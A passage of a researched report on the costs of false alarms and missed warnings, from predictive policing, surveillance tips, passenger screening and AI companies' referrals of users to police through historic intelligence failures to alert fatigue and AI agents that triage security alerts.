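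The department's approved bulletins warned that a listing was not grounds to stop or arrest anybody. One area's bulletins nevertheless advised officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". The practical effect was small for most people. Nearly half had no more than one entry in the database after being listed, and officers who went to check on somebody usually failed to find the person. The inspector general could connect one complaint and one use of force to the program, but for about half of the recorded activity could not tell whether the program had prompted it. The department suspended the program in August 2018, and Courthouse News later reported that the department would stop collecting information on people it deemed most likely to commit crimes.

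### Surveillance tips and airline passengers

Security services have published far less, but two sets of figures exist. After September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications without court warrants, and the agency passed leads from this programme to the FBI. Congress later ordered a review by the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the office that coordinates US intelligence. When the public version of the review appeared, WBUR (2009) reported that most of the leads had no connection to terrorism.

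A fuller version, which the government released years later after a lawsuit by The New York Times, gave the result of an FBI study of tips from 2001 to 2005. According to Gant News, the study found that 1.2% of the tips had made a significant contribution. The bar for "significant" was fairly low, since a tip qualified if it helped to identify a terrorist, led to the deportation of a suspect or produced an informant.

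FBI officials still called the programme useful, and many of the agents whom the Offices of Inspectors General (2009) interviewed thought that the mere possibility of a useful lead justified the work. By the threshold in the previous section, a 1.2% chance is worth pursuing if a miss is at least about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a terrorist attack plausibly is that bad, but most of these successes contributed to an investigation rather than preventing an attack, and a deportation is worth much less than preventing an attack.

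The agents' complaints are more informative than the percentage. Some said that the tips contained too little detail, and managers of field counterterrorism programmes said that the FBI had not adequately prioritised the tips. Without a ranking, an agent had to treat a stranger's phone number as seriously as a plotter's. Secrecy also kept the staff who received a tip from learning enough about its origin to judge it themselves.

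Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking records to national police units. Software compares the records with police databases and with preset criteria meant to pick out unknown suspects, and a member of staff must review every match before it goes any further. In 2019, according to the European Commission, the software flagged about 5,900 of every million passengers (0.59%), and staff passed on about 1,100 (0.11%) to the authorities for further examination.

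In its 2022 judgment in case C-817/19, the EU Court of Justice noted that human review in 2018 and 2019 had found the match to be wrong for at least five out of six of the travellers flagged. One source of error is that a booking need not include a date of birth, so a traveller can match a wanted person simply by having the same name.

Passenger screening had a precision of at most one in six, far higher than Chicago's, but it counted hits differently. A hit in Chicago meant that somebody had died, while a hit in passenger screening meant that a member of staff had agreed with the software after looking at the same booking record and some police files. The court's figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of flagged passengers who were terrorists or serious criminals, and the true share could be much lower. The figure also leaves out wanted people whom the software never flagged.

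The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It treated human review as essential and ruled out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human intervention or review. Human review might also make such a poor hit rate tolerable. A passenger whom the reviewer clears may never learn that the software flagged him, although a stranger has still read his travel records. If the reviewer refers a passenger to the police, they may question or search him on arrival.

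### When an AI company reports its own users

Until recently most tips to the police came from people who had seen or heard something, but AI companies now also report what their users type. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the conversation in context and dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

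Imminence had been the test for some time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* described a similar rule after a murder-suicide in Connecticut that press reports had linked to ChatGPT. In the 2026 version, the criteria are also flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon and a date in a chat.

A strict threshold for telling the police can miss a real attacker, as happened in Canada. About eight months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned the shooter's account. Staff considered telling the police at the time but decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold, which required a credible and imminent plan. Few people have an imminent plan that far ahead. The system had raised an alert, so the miss came from the human reviewers' decision.

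In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny noted in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that there was no baseline to compare the figure with. Nobody outside the company can say how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those staff read, or how many of the people referred turned out to be writing fiction or venting.

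Two hundred referrals a quarter would add little to the police's workload, since the FBI's tip line alone receives close to 400,000 tips in that time. OpenAI also makes far more reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, which go to the US clearing house for such material. Its *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent message requires a judgment about intent. The small number of violence referrals suggests that OpenAI sends the police only its strongest cases, which should keep false alarms down but makes misses more likely.

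Understaffing may also cause misses. The summary of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. If so, some threats could go unreported because nobody got to them.

Courts have recorded the outcome of one referral from 2026. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), he described how he would wait for her with flowers in the car park of her gym and shoot her, then himself, if she refused to take him back. OpenAI's automated system flagged the chats, staff reviewed them, and the company told the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest.

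Besides the chats, detectives had the woman's screenshots of his harassing messages and her description of him as jealous and controlling. This evidence, which the system had never seen, supported the hypothesis before anybody was arrested, as ought to happen with any lead. ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation without a formal conviction. As in the preschool case, nobody can know whether he would have carried out the killing.

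The records that reached the sheriff contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. His threats were explicit enough that the omission probably made no difference. In a less clear case it could matter a great deal, because a violent sentence reads differently when the chatbot has just proposed a crime story. Huxiu also warns that people who know a company may report them might stop confiding in the chatbot, which would hide some who need help and some who are dangerous.

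OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report, expected in 2027 according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be most useful if it gave the number of users at each stage, from automatic flag to referral, and the outcome of each referral where the police will share it. Without outcomes, the company will have only its own reviewers' judgments and no way to check whether they were right.

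### How a prediction can confirm itself

All of these hit rates depend on records that people make, and a prediction can change which records get made. Suppose two districts of a town each have 100 petty offences a month, and residents report 20 of them in each district. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol sees and records three further offences a month. Last month, by chance, District A had 21 records and District B had 20. The software predicts more crime in A, so the department sends eight patrols there.

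| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Offences that take place | 100 | 100 |
| Offences that residents report | 20 | 20 |
| Patrols | 8 | 2 |
| Offences that patrols record | 24 | 6 |
| Total records | 44 | 26 |

The new records show 69% more crime in A, so the software sends the eight patrols there again the next month. After a year, A has 528 new records and B has 312. An auditor who compares the monthly predictions with the records will find that the software was right 12 times out of 12, although the two districts had the same amount of crime throughout.

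The loop depends on how the department allocates patrols. If it had allocated them in proportion to the previous month's records, residents' reports would gradually have closed the gap between the two districts. Without those reports, the accidental gap from the first month would have remained indefinitely. The loop is strongest where most records come from what police observe themselves and the software sends nearly all patrols to the top-ranked places.

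In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published version of the PredPol algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime and compared the result with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. The survey suggested that drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to neighbourhoods where police had already made many drug arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac assumed that targeting an area would increase its recorded crime by 20%, the algorithm's predicted risk for the same areas rose steadily.

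In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled a city as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Police draw a ball, visit that neighbourhood, and add another ball of the same colour if they find a crime. With two neighbourhoods, the one with slightly more crime ends up with nearly all the visits. Reports from residents weaken this effect but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues proposed giving less weight to crimes that officers found in places where the software was very likely to send them. In the invented town, this amounts to dividing each district's patrol records by its number of patrols, which gives three per patrol in both districts and removes the false difference.

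The loop is not inevitable. A follow-up to the Los Angeles trial found more arrests in the places that the algorithm selected, but higher crime rates there seemed to account for them, and the proportion of arrested people who were minorities did not change significantly. That trial concerned burglary and vehicle crime, which victims tend to report whether or not a patrol was nearby. Drug deals usually enter the records only if an officer sees them.

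Lists of people can have the same problem. The Los Angeles scheme gave a point for each "quality police contact", which staff said meant a recorded stop involving a gun, so a bulletin could raise someone's score by leading officers to stop them more often. In Chicago, being on the list led to more recorded contacts, so any later model that treated contacts as a sign of risk would have partly reflected the earlier list.

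Intelligence files are more like police records of drug deals than records of stolen cars, because few members of the public report plots and a service learns most of what it knows about a group by watching it. An AI system that searches old files for support for a new threat hypothesis will therefore find the most material on people the service has already investigated, including those it investigated because of an earlier false alarm. An analyst could correct for some of this if each record included the reason someone made it, since records that trace back to the same mistaken flag are not independent of each other.

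## What do past intelligence failures show about missed warnings and false ones?

Before the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, someone inside government had suggested something close to what happened, but too few of the people in charge believed it. In 2002, US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake and warned of Iraqi weapons that did not exist.

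Official inquiries had access to secret files and to the analysts, and they examined these cases in far more detail than any audit has examined police software. They can show how a warning gets lost but not how often this happens, because nobody investigates ordinary periods when the same habits did no harm.

### Why surprise attacks succeed

*Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, is the classic account of the Japanese attack in December 1941. US agencies held much evidence that pointed to the attack, but no office had all of it. Secrecy rules kept some of it from people who needed it, and bureaucracy delayed other pieces. Some was lost in noise, meaning signals that pointed elsewhere, such as to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Some of that noise was accurate, since Japan also attacked southward.

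The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, instead saw the danger in a "poverty of expectations", the habit of watching for a few familiar dangers rather than the likely ones. Correcting that habit adds to the noise, because a service that considers more kinds of attack will find more of its incoming reports relevant and have more to search through.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts (1978) argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence about an enemy's intentions is ambiguous, and the usual remedies either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. One remedy is worst-case analysis, or planning for the most harmful thing an enemy might do. A service that did this would seldom miss an attack, but it would warn of one almost constantly, and its readers would soon ignore the warnings. Betts thought that major failures came mainly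 from leaders who dismissed correct estimates, rather than from analysts who overlooked the evidence.

He also repeated a story about a retired British Foreign Office official who had denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was about to break out. The official was right about 96% of the time, but his two errors were the two world wars.

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote a study for the CIA of why it was slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall in 1979, and later examined the Iraq case. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he found that analysts often held beliefs that no evidence could have disproved, left crucial assumptions unexamined and did not ask what evidence they should expect to see if they were right. Yet he concluded that better analysis would mostly have made them less certain, without leading them to a fundamentally different answer.

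The most reasonable reading of the evidence can still be wrong. If a service correctly gives each of ten possible attacks a 10% chance, about one of them will happen. An inquiry into that attack will find that analysts called it unlikely, even though they may have made no mistake.

### Israel in 1973: the price of a false alarm

In May 1973 Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, feared an Egyptian attack, and the army went on a costly alert, but no attack came. Betts learned from the scholar Michael Handel that Elazar then lost credibility with his colleagues and complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he correctly feared an attack but could not persuade them. Israeli commanders thought an attack was less likely that month than they had in May.

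One false alarm should not have damaged his credibility so much. Suppose his colleagues had thought it equally likely that he was a good judge, whose warnings of war come true 30% of the time, or a nervous one, whose warnings come true 5% of the time. Since 70% of the good judge's warnings would be false, and 95% of the nervous one's, the quiet summer was only weak evidence that he was the nervous one. His colleagues should have lowered the chance that he was a good judge from 50% to 42%, and their confidence in his next warning from 17.5% to about 16%.

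These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever even a good judge's warnings are usually wrong. If Elazar had put the chance of war at 30% in May, the absence of a war would not have proved him wrong. People seem to lose trust faster than this arithmetic justifies, and experimenters have since studied the effect in the laboratory.

The alarm in May only partly explains the failure. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, quotes the scholar Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that many people inside military intelligence warned of the danger and that its chief, Eli Zeira, ignored them. Betts also attributed much of the failure to officials who disregarded warning signs because the signs contradicted finished reports that played down the chance of war.

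### September 2001: a plot nobody put together

The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the September 11 attacks, found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Yet the Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* lists several people who had imagined something very similar. In 1995 a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In 1998 US agencies received a report that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

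In August 1999, security analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered how Osama bin Laden's followers might hijack a plane, and included a suicide operation among the possibilities. They judged it unlikely because they assumed the hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners, which a suicide operation would not allow. They reasoned soundly from a wrong assumption, which is the pattern Jervis described.

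Before 9/11, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, and nobody in the government asked what else would have to be true if somebody were planning such an attack. The 9/11 Commission believed that if the Center had done this analysis, it would soon have noticed that the plotters needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, which terrorists had never had before.

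The FBI already held two pieces of information that would have been useful to anyone looking for such pilots. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August agents in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose instructors had become suspicious because he wanted to learn to handle a jumbo jet. Nobody connected either piece of information to the 1999 scenario.

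The Counterterrorist Center was short of time and people. Its 30 to 40 analysts worked mostly on problems of collecting intelligence, and the head of its new strategic assessments branch started work on 10 September 2001. Officials also had other warnings to consider. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA had repeatedly warned in the spring that Abu Zubaydah, a major figure in earlier plots, was planning an operation. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat warnings.

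The commission acknowledged that it was writing with hindsight. An analyst who had done the same exercise for truck bombs, ports and water supplies would have had a long list of signs to watch for. Most would have pointed to harmless people, just as nearly all flight students only want to become pilots. Still, a search for flight students with some link to al-Qaeda would have started with far fewer people than were in the national databases that data miners wanted to search after the attacks.

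### Iraq in 2002: a theory that nothing could disprove

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably had stocks of chemical ones. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no substantial stocks of these weapons and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991.

The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq traces the false alarm of 2002 partly to a miss in 1990. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies were shocked to learn that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought. In Elazar's case the order was reversed, and a false alarm helped to cause a miss.

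The commission thought it reasonable to suppose that Iraq still had hidden weapons, given its record of using and concealing them. Over time, however, analysts began to presume that Iraq had them and to require proof that it did not. They then treated contrary evidence as a sign of deception. For example, Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraqis said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

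A country would deny having a secret nuclear programme whether or not it had one, so the denial had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed anyone's estimate. The tubes' match with the rockets was much more probable if they were meant for rockets than if they were meant for centrifuges, so it should have lowered the probability of the centrifuge theory. Failing to find evidence that would have made a hypothesis more probable must make it less probable, if only slightly.

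An empty search is weaker evidence against hidden weapons when a country is good at hiding them, but it is still evidence against them. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and think any one search would miss them 80% of the time. One empty search should lower their confidence to 76%, and ten should lower it to about 30%, provided the searches are independent. If one unreliable informant supplied all ten addresses, the searches would not be independent, and finding nothing would reveal more about his reliability than about whether the weapons exist.

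The evidence in favour was less independent than it looked. Almost everything the agencies knew about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Officials had discredited another source almost a year before Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations, but that source's claims still appeared in both the speech and the 2002 estimate. The agencies had no uniform rule requiring them to recall reports they knew were false.

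Intelligence officers use the term circular reporting for a single claim that arrives by several routes and so looks like several. Repetition in the president's daily briefing had much the same effect. The WMD Commission found that a steady run of reports on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Like the neighbour's three complaints, the repeats should not have raised anyone's confidence, but a fabricated claim is much harder to recognise as a single claim when it reaches an analyst as a cable, an estimate and a briefing.

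The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, and Jervis also rejected that explanation. He judged the analysts less harshly than the commission did because he thought some of their wrong inferences fit the available information better than the right ones did. Both accounts support the view that the hypothesis was reasonable but the agencies were too confident in it.

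### October 2023: the plan was in the files

Hamas-led attackers killed nearly 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and took 251 hostage. Israel had obtained versions of the battle plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and 2022. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had not considered the plan a realistic threat, according to its published findings on its own failure, which Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) summarises. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that the agency never made the plan a reference scenario, meaning a threat that a service prepares for and uses to interpret new information.

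The Israeli army's review, described in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), found that officers had wrongly assumed that Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one. Hamas used deception to encourage that belief. The most extreme scenario at the army's Southern Command, according to Ynet's news report *'Jericho Wall'*, involved several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, but thousands came.

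Some people did take the plan seriously. Ynet has also reported that in July 2022 a senior officer ordered preparations for war based on it, but that none followed. Two or three junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. Hanauer and Connell, in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote a message warning that Hamas's training showed some of its forces had practised it. In September 2023 the army set up red teams to challenge prevailing assumptions, but they largely agreed with those assumptions.

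The last chance to foresee the attack came when Hamas gradually activated 45 Israeli SIM cards, starting on the evening of 5 October. Agents discounted this because a similar number had come into use at the same time a year earlier, without an attack. Their reasoning was partly sound, since a sign that also appears in quiet years is weaker evidence, but one quiet year is a small sample. The services were also poor judges of which occasions had been harmless, as they learned only during the war that Hamas had come close to launching the plan in the spring of 2022 and again in 2023.

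At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet told other agencies that the activations and other signs could point to an offensive, and at about 4:30 it sent a small team south. Even a very small probability of invasion justified doing more, because missing an invasion is so much worse than a night of needless alert. The objection that an army cannot stand ready for every odd sign is weaker here, because the Shin Bet was comparing that night with only one earlier occasion.

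These findings come mostly from organisations that investigated themselves. Israel National News reported that a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 army inquiries and called a few unsatisfactory. It said that the army had not adequately investigated its handling of the plan, but that the surprise clearly did not result from a lack of intelligence. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reported that another retired general, Roni Numa, then led a review of how the plan was handled and blamed reliance on technology. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that, three years after the attack, the country was still waiting for a state commission, which could also examine the politicians.

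The Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 war, also found that Israel had underestimated its enemy and missed warning signs, according to the Center for Israel Education. Bar-Joseph sees an important difference in that one chief overruled many dissenters in 1973, whereas most of the intelligence directorate agreed with its chief in 2023. A rule that leaders must hear dissent would have helped Elazar's side in 1973 more than the couple of junior officers who dissented in 2023.

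### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A correct warning can look like a false alarm afterward. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on the case in which analysts correctly predict war, but the attacker loses surprise and cancels, so the prediction turns out false. Cynthia Grabo made the same point about reputations in *Warning Intelligence*. The public remembers disasters like Pearl Harbor, but when a warning succeeds nothing happens, and it is rarely possible to prove that the forecast averted anything.

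This warning paradox also distorts measures of how accurate warnings are. Suppose a service issues 100 warnings, of which 20 concern real plots, and by acting on all of them it stops 15. Someone who counts only the attacks that took place will find five correct warnings and calculate a precision of 5%, when the true figure is 20%. A manager may then decide that the warnings are too unreliable to act on. The error would be worse in a model trained on these records, which would learn to give low scores to the kinds of plot that the service is best at stopping.

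The timing of a warning matters too. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must either alert a decision maker now or wait until she knows more, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. Waiting leaves less time to prevent the attack. An early warning is more likely to look false afterwards, because it gives the decision maker more time to stop the attack it predicts.

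Bad forecasters can use the same paradox to defend their false alarms. Elazar could have said that his alert in May had frightened Egypt off, and nobody in Israel could have disproved it at the time. The prosecutors made a similarly hard-to-disprove claim when they credited the FBI with preventing a shooting at a preschool.

A service can partly avoid this problem by judging warnings by whether someone was planning an attack instead of whether one took place. Searching a suspect's home may answer that within days. With a foreign army or an organisation like Hamas, it may take years. Israel learned only after invading Gaza that Hamas had nearly attacked on earlier occasions in 2022 and 2023.

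### What a machine that proposes hypotheses would change

An AI system that writes many threat hypotheses would have been most useful before September 2001. A current language model asked how al-Qaeda might use an aircraft would quickly suggest a suicide hijacking and note the need for a pilot. With access to the FBI's files, it could then have searched for flight students and found both the Phoenix warning and Moussaoui. But in 2001, as in 1941, different agencies held the relevant records under secrecy rules, which also apply to software.

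In the Iraq case, analysts needed to pay more attention to innocent explanations. A model could have listed the evidence they should expect if the aluminum tubes were for rockets, or if Saddam Hussein had secretly destroyed his weapons. Analysts do something similar by hand when they use the structured techniques that US agencies promoted after the Iraq inquiries.

The same system would add to the flood of warnings. If it had sent the Counterterrorist Center 1,000 plausible plots a month, each analyst would have had around 30 more to check. It could also make circular reporting harder to detect. One tool might summarise an informant's claim, and another might later find the filed summary and cite it as corroboration. Each rewriting changes the words and may drop the informant's identity, so an analyst sees what look like separate reports. A language model can also invent a cover story to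 explain away any awkward fact, much as the Iraq analysts did.

Software could reduce circular reporting if it attached the original source to every claim and kept that label through each summary, which no system at the US agencies did in 2002. If a source turned out to have lied, the service could then find and correct everything that depended on him.

The main objection to expecting much from AI here is that most of these services did not lack hypotheses. In 1973 Elazar and many intelligence officers had the right one. In 2023 Israel had Hamas's own plan, and no machine-written scenario could have been more persuasive. A model that relied on the army's assessments of Hamas would probably have rated an invasion unlikely, as the red teams did. Betts's argument about leaders who dismiss correct estimates applies at least as strongly to estimates from software.

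This objection seems right about 1973 and 2023 and about half right about 2001, when the general idea existed but nobody had connected it to the evidence. An explicit probability might have helped Israel's officers more than another scenario. An officer who reads that an invasion is unrealistic has no reason to act, but one who reads that its probability has risen from 0.5% to 2% since the spring can consider whether that justifies an alert. But the number would have had to come from the analysts who thought the plan unrealistic, or from a model that used their reports.

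## What do false alarms do to analysts, and does AI triage reduce the load?

False alarms take up analysts' time and can also cause misses. An analyst may never reach the alert that matters, may reach it but not believe it, or may look straight at it and not notice it. These failures have different causes, and a tool that prevents one can make another worse. Most of the field evidence comes from security operations centres.

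### More alerts than hours

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres. Those who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked for large companies with fewer than 20 analysts. Twenty analysts on eight-hour shifts have 9,600 minutes between them, or just under six seconds per alert. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can check 960 alerts, about 1% of the day's total.

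The number of real attacks analysts find then depends mostly on which 960 alerts they choose. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large centre where only about 0.01% of alerts came from true attacks. At that rate, 100,000 alerts include about ten real ones, and analysts who picked 960 a day at random would find one about every ten days.

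According to Ndichu and colleagues, security teams decide which alerts to read by writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, or relying on the severity scores their tools assign. Each shortcut saves time but leaves a gap that a skilled attacker can exploit, for example by keeping every step of an intrusion below the severity level that analysts check.

The FBI's tip line has a milder version of the problem. It receives 4,300 tips a day, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 90 people working a full shift, which a large agency can staff.

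### When people stop believing the alarm

More staff would fix overload but would not restore trust in a system that is usually wrong. This loss of trust is called the cry-wolf effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) describes experiments in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought a real danger was. When threats are rare, this habit leads people to miss many of them. Suppose 10 of 100 alarms are real, and an analyst who knows this checks only ten, without knowing which are real. She will catch about one real threat and miss about nine. By the formula given earlier, she should have checked all 100 if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a wasted check.

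The usual example is the 2013 theft of customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target. A $1.6 million malware detector that Target had installed months earlier raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to the main security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malicious file automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm because frequent false alarms breed mistrust. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, say only that the team failed to act for unknown reasons, which is the safer reading because we can't tell from one ignored alarm why the team ignored it.

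Outside the laboratory, people seem to tolerate more false alarms than the experiments suggest. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern states and compared their answers with the record of warnings in their counties. In the average respondent's county, about 87% of warnings had been false, and for roughly 30% of respondents, all the warnings had been. Yet a county's share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, such as sheltering. Residents also overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act.

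However, Lim and colleagues review an earlier analysis which found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after controlling for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and the length of warning. Casualty counts are better evidence than people's own accounts of what they did, so people probably do respond less to warnings after too many false alarms.

The tornado results may not transfer to analysts. A family shelters for a few minutes on a few days a year, and hardly anyone counts the false warnings. An analyst closes false alarms all day and knows well how often the system is wrong, so the cry-wolf effect is likely to be stronger for analysts than for people who receive tornado warnings.

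### Overlooking what is rare

An analyst with plenty of time and full trust in the system can still miss a threat because threats are rare. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for target objects in images that resembled X-rayed baggage. The searchers' error rate was 7% when half of the bags contained a target, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

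Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, assembled 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. Earlier work had consistently found that people distinguish targets from harmless objects almost as well when targets are rare as when they are common. Rarity changes how much evidence people want before they say "yes" and, according to a leading theory, how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people miss more of them and usually raise fewer false alarms. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

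Wanting more evidence when guns are rare is partly sensible. By Bayes' rule, the same ambiguous shape is then less likely to be a gun, so someone trying to minimize errors should become stricter. But a missed gun is far worse than a needless bag search, and the searchers adjust as if the two errors were about equally bad.

This effect depends heavily on feedback. A searcher who learns after every bag that she was right to say "nothing there" becomes less and less willing to report a threat. Caruso and colleagues describe several recent experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, in which the effect disappeared when people received no feedback. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories, the effect reversed, and people without feedback stretched a category to include milder cases as it became rarer.

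A network analyst, who gets quick feedback, may therefore become too strict about what counts as a threat, while an intelligence analyst, who seldom gets any, may slowly begin to treat ordinary angry remarks as threats. This is an extrapolation, since most of the experiments used images and none used written tips or intelligence reports.

### What analysts say about false alarms

Analysts' accounts vary. After their survey, Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people at seven centres. The paper's title comes from one interviewee's impression that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In the survey, one respondent reported that about one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another reported 50 in 200.

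The interviewees attributed most of their false alarms to what they called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects a pattern that has an innocent cause. One centre had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. These count as false alarms here because nobody was attacking. A more sensitive detector would not help, because the detector already works as designed. The analyst needs to know what the customer sells to recognise that the alarm is false.

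Interviewees at centres that monitor other companies' networks described pressure to report anything suspicious, for fear of fines or of looking incompetent. Reporting uncertain alerts protects the centre but leaves its customers to deal with the false alarms.

Kokulu and colleagues, by contrast, interviewed 18 analysts and managers, and 15 said false positives were not a major issue. Only 12.5% of analysts and 20% of managers complained of a high false positive rate, whereas 71% of analysts and 60% of managers complained that they could not see all the devices on their network. When false alarms appeared, interviewees adjusted the rules that produced them. One manager said he could remove every false positive this way, "but I am going to miss some of the true positives".

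The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Benign triggers repeat, so teams can write rules to silence them, and teams that do will feel that false alarms are under control. But neither study measured how many attacks those rules also silenced, and interviews are a poor way to find out because people cannot report attacks they never saw.

### AI agents that close alerts

The obvious remedy is to let software check alerts and close the harmless ones. Earlier tools only sorted alerts, but agents built on large language models can also search logs and write up what they find. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small subset came from working centres. The best recent figures come from benchmarks, collections of test cases with known answers.

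*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 794 cases based on 129 patterns from the incident records of Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company. The researchers replayed these patterns in test environments, using either real attack steps or innocent activity that looked similar. The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. The researchers estimated that experienced human analysts catch roughly 85–90% of attacks and correctly reject 70–80% of false alarms, but those figures come from ordinary operations, not the same cases.

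Attacks made up 60% of the benchmark. The table shows what the same two rates would give if attacks were rarer.

| Share of alerts that are attacks | Total alerts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the benchmark) | 794 | 461 of 475 | 85 | 84% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 971 of 1,000 | 26,334 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 9.7 of 10 | 26,597 | 0.04% |

At a base rate of 1%, about 27 of every 28 alerts that the agent passes on are false. The likelihood ratio is about 3.7, because the agent still flags more than a quarter of harmless alerts. The figures for human analysts imply a ratio of between about 3 and 4.5, so a flag from the agent is about as strong evidence of an attack as a flag from a person. The agent catches more attacks than a person does, mostly because it flags alerts more readily. Its precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, may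 be lower than these figures suggest. The paper's breakdown by type of attack implies that the agent rejects about 69% of harmless alerts, which would give a precision of 3%.

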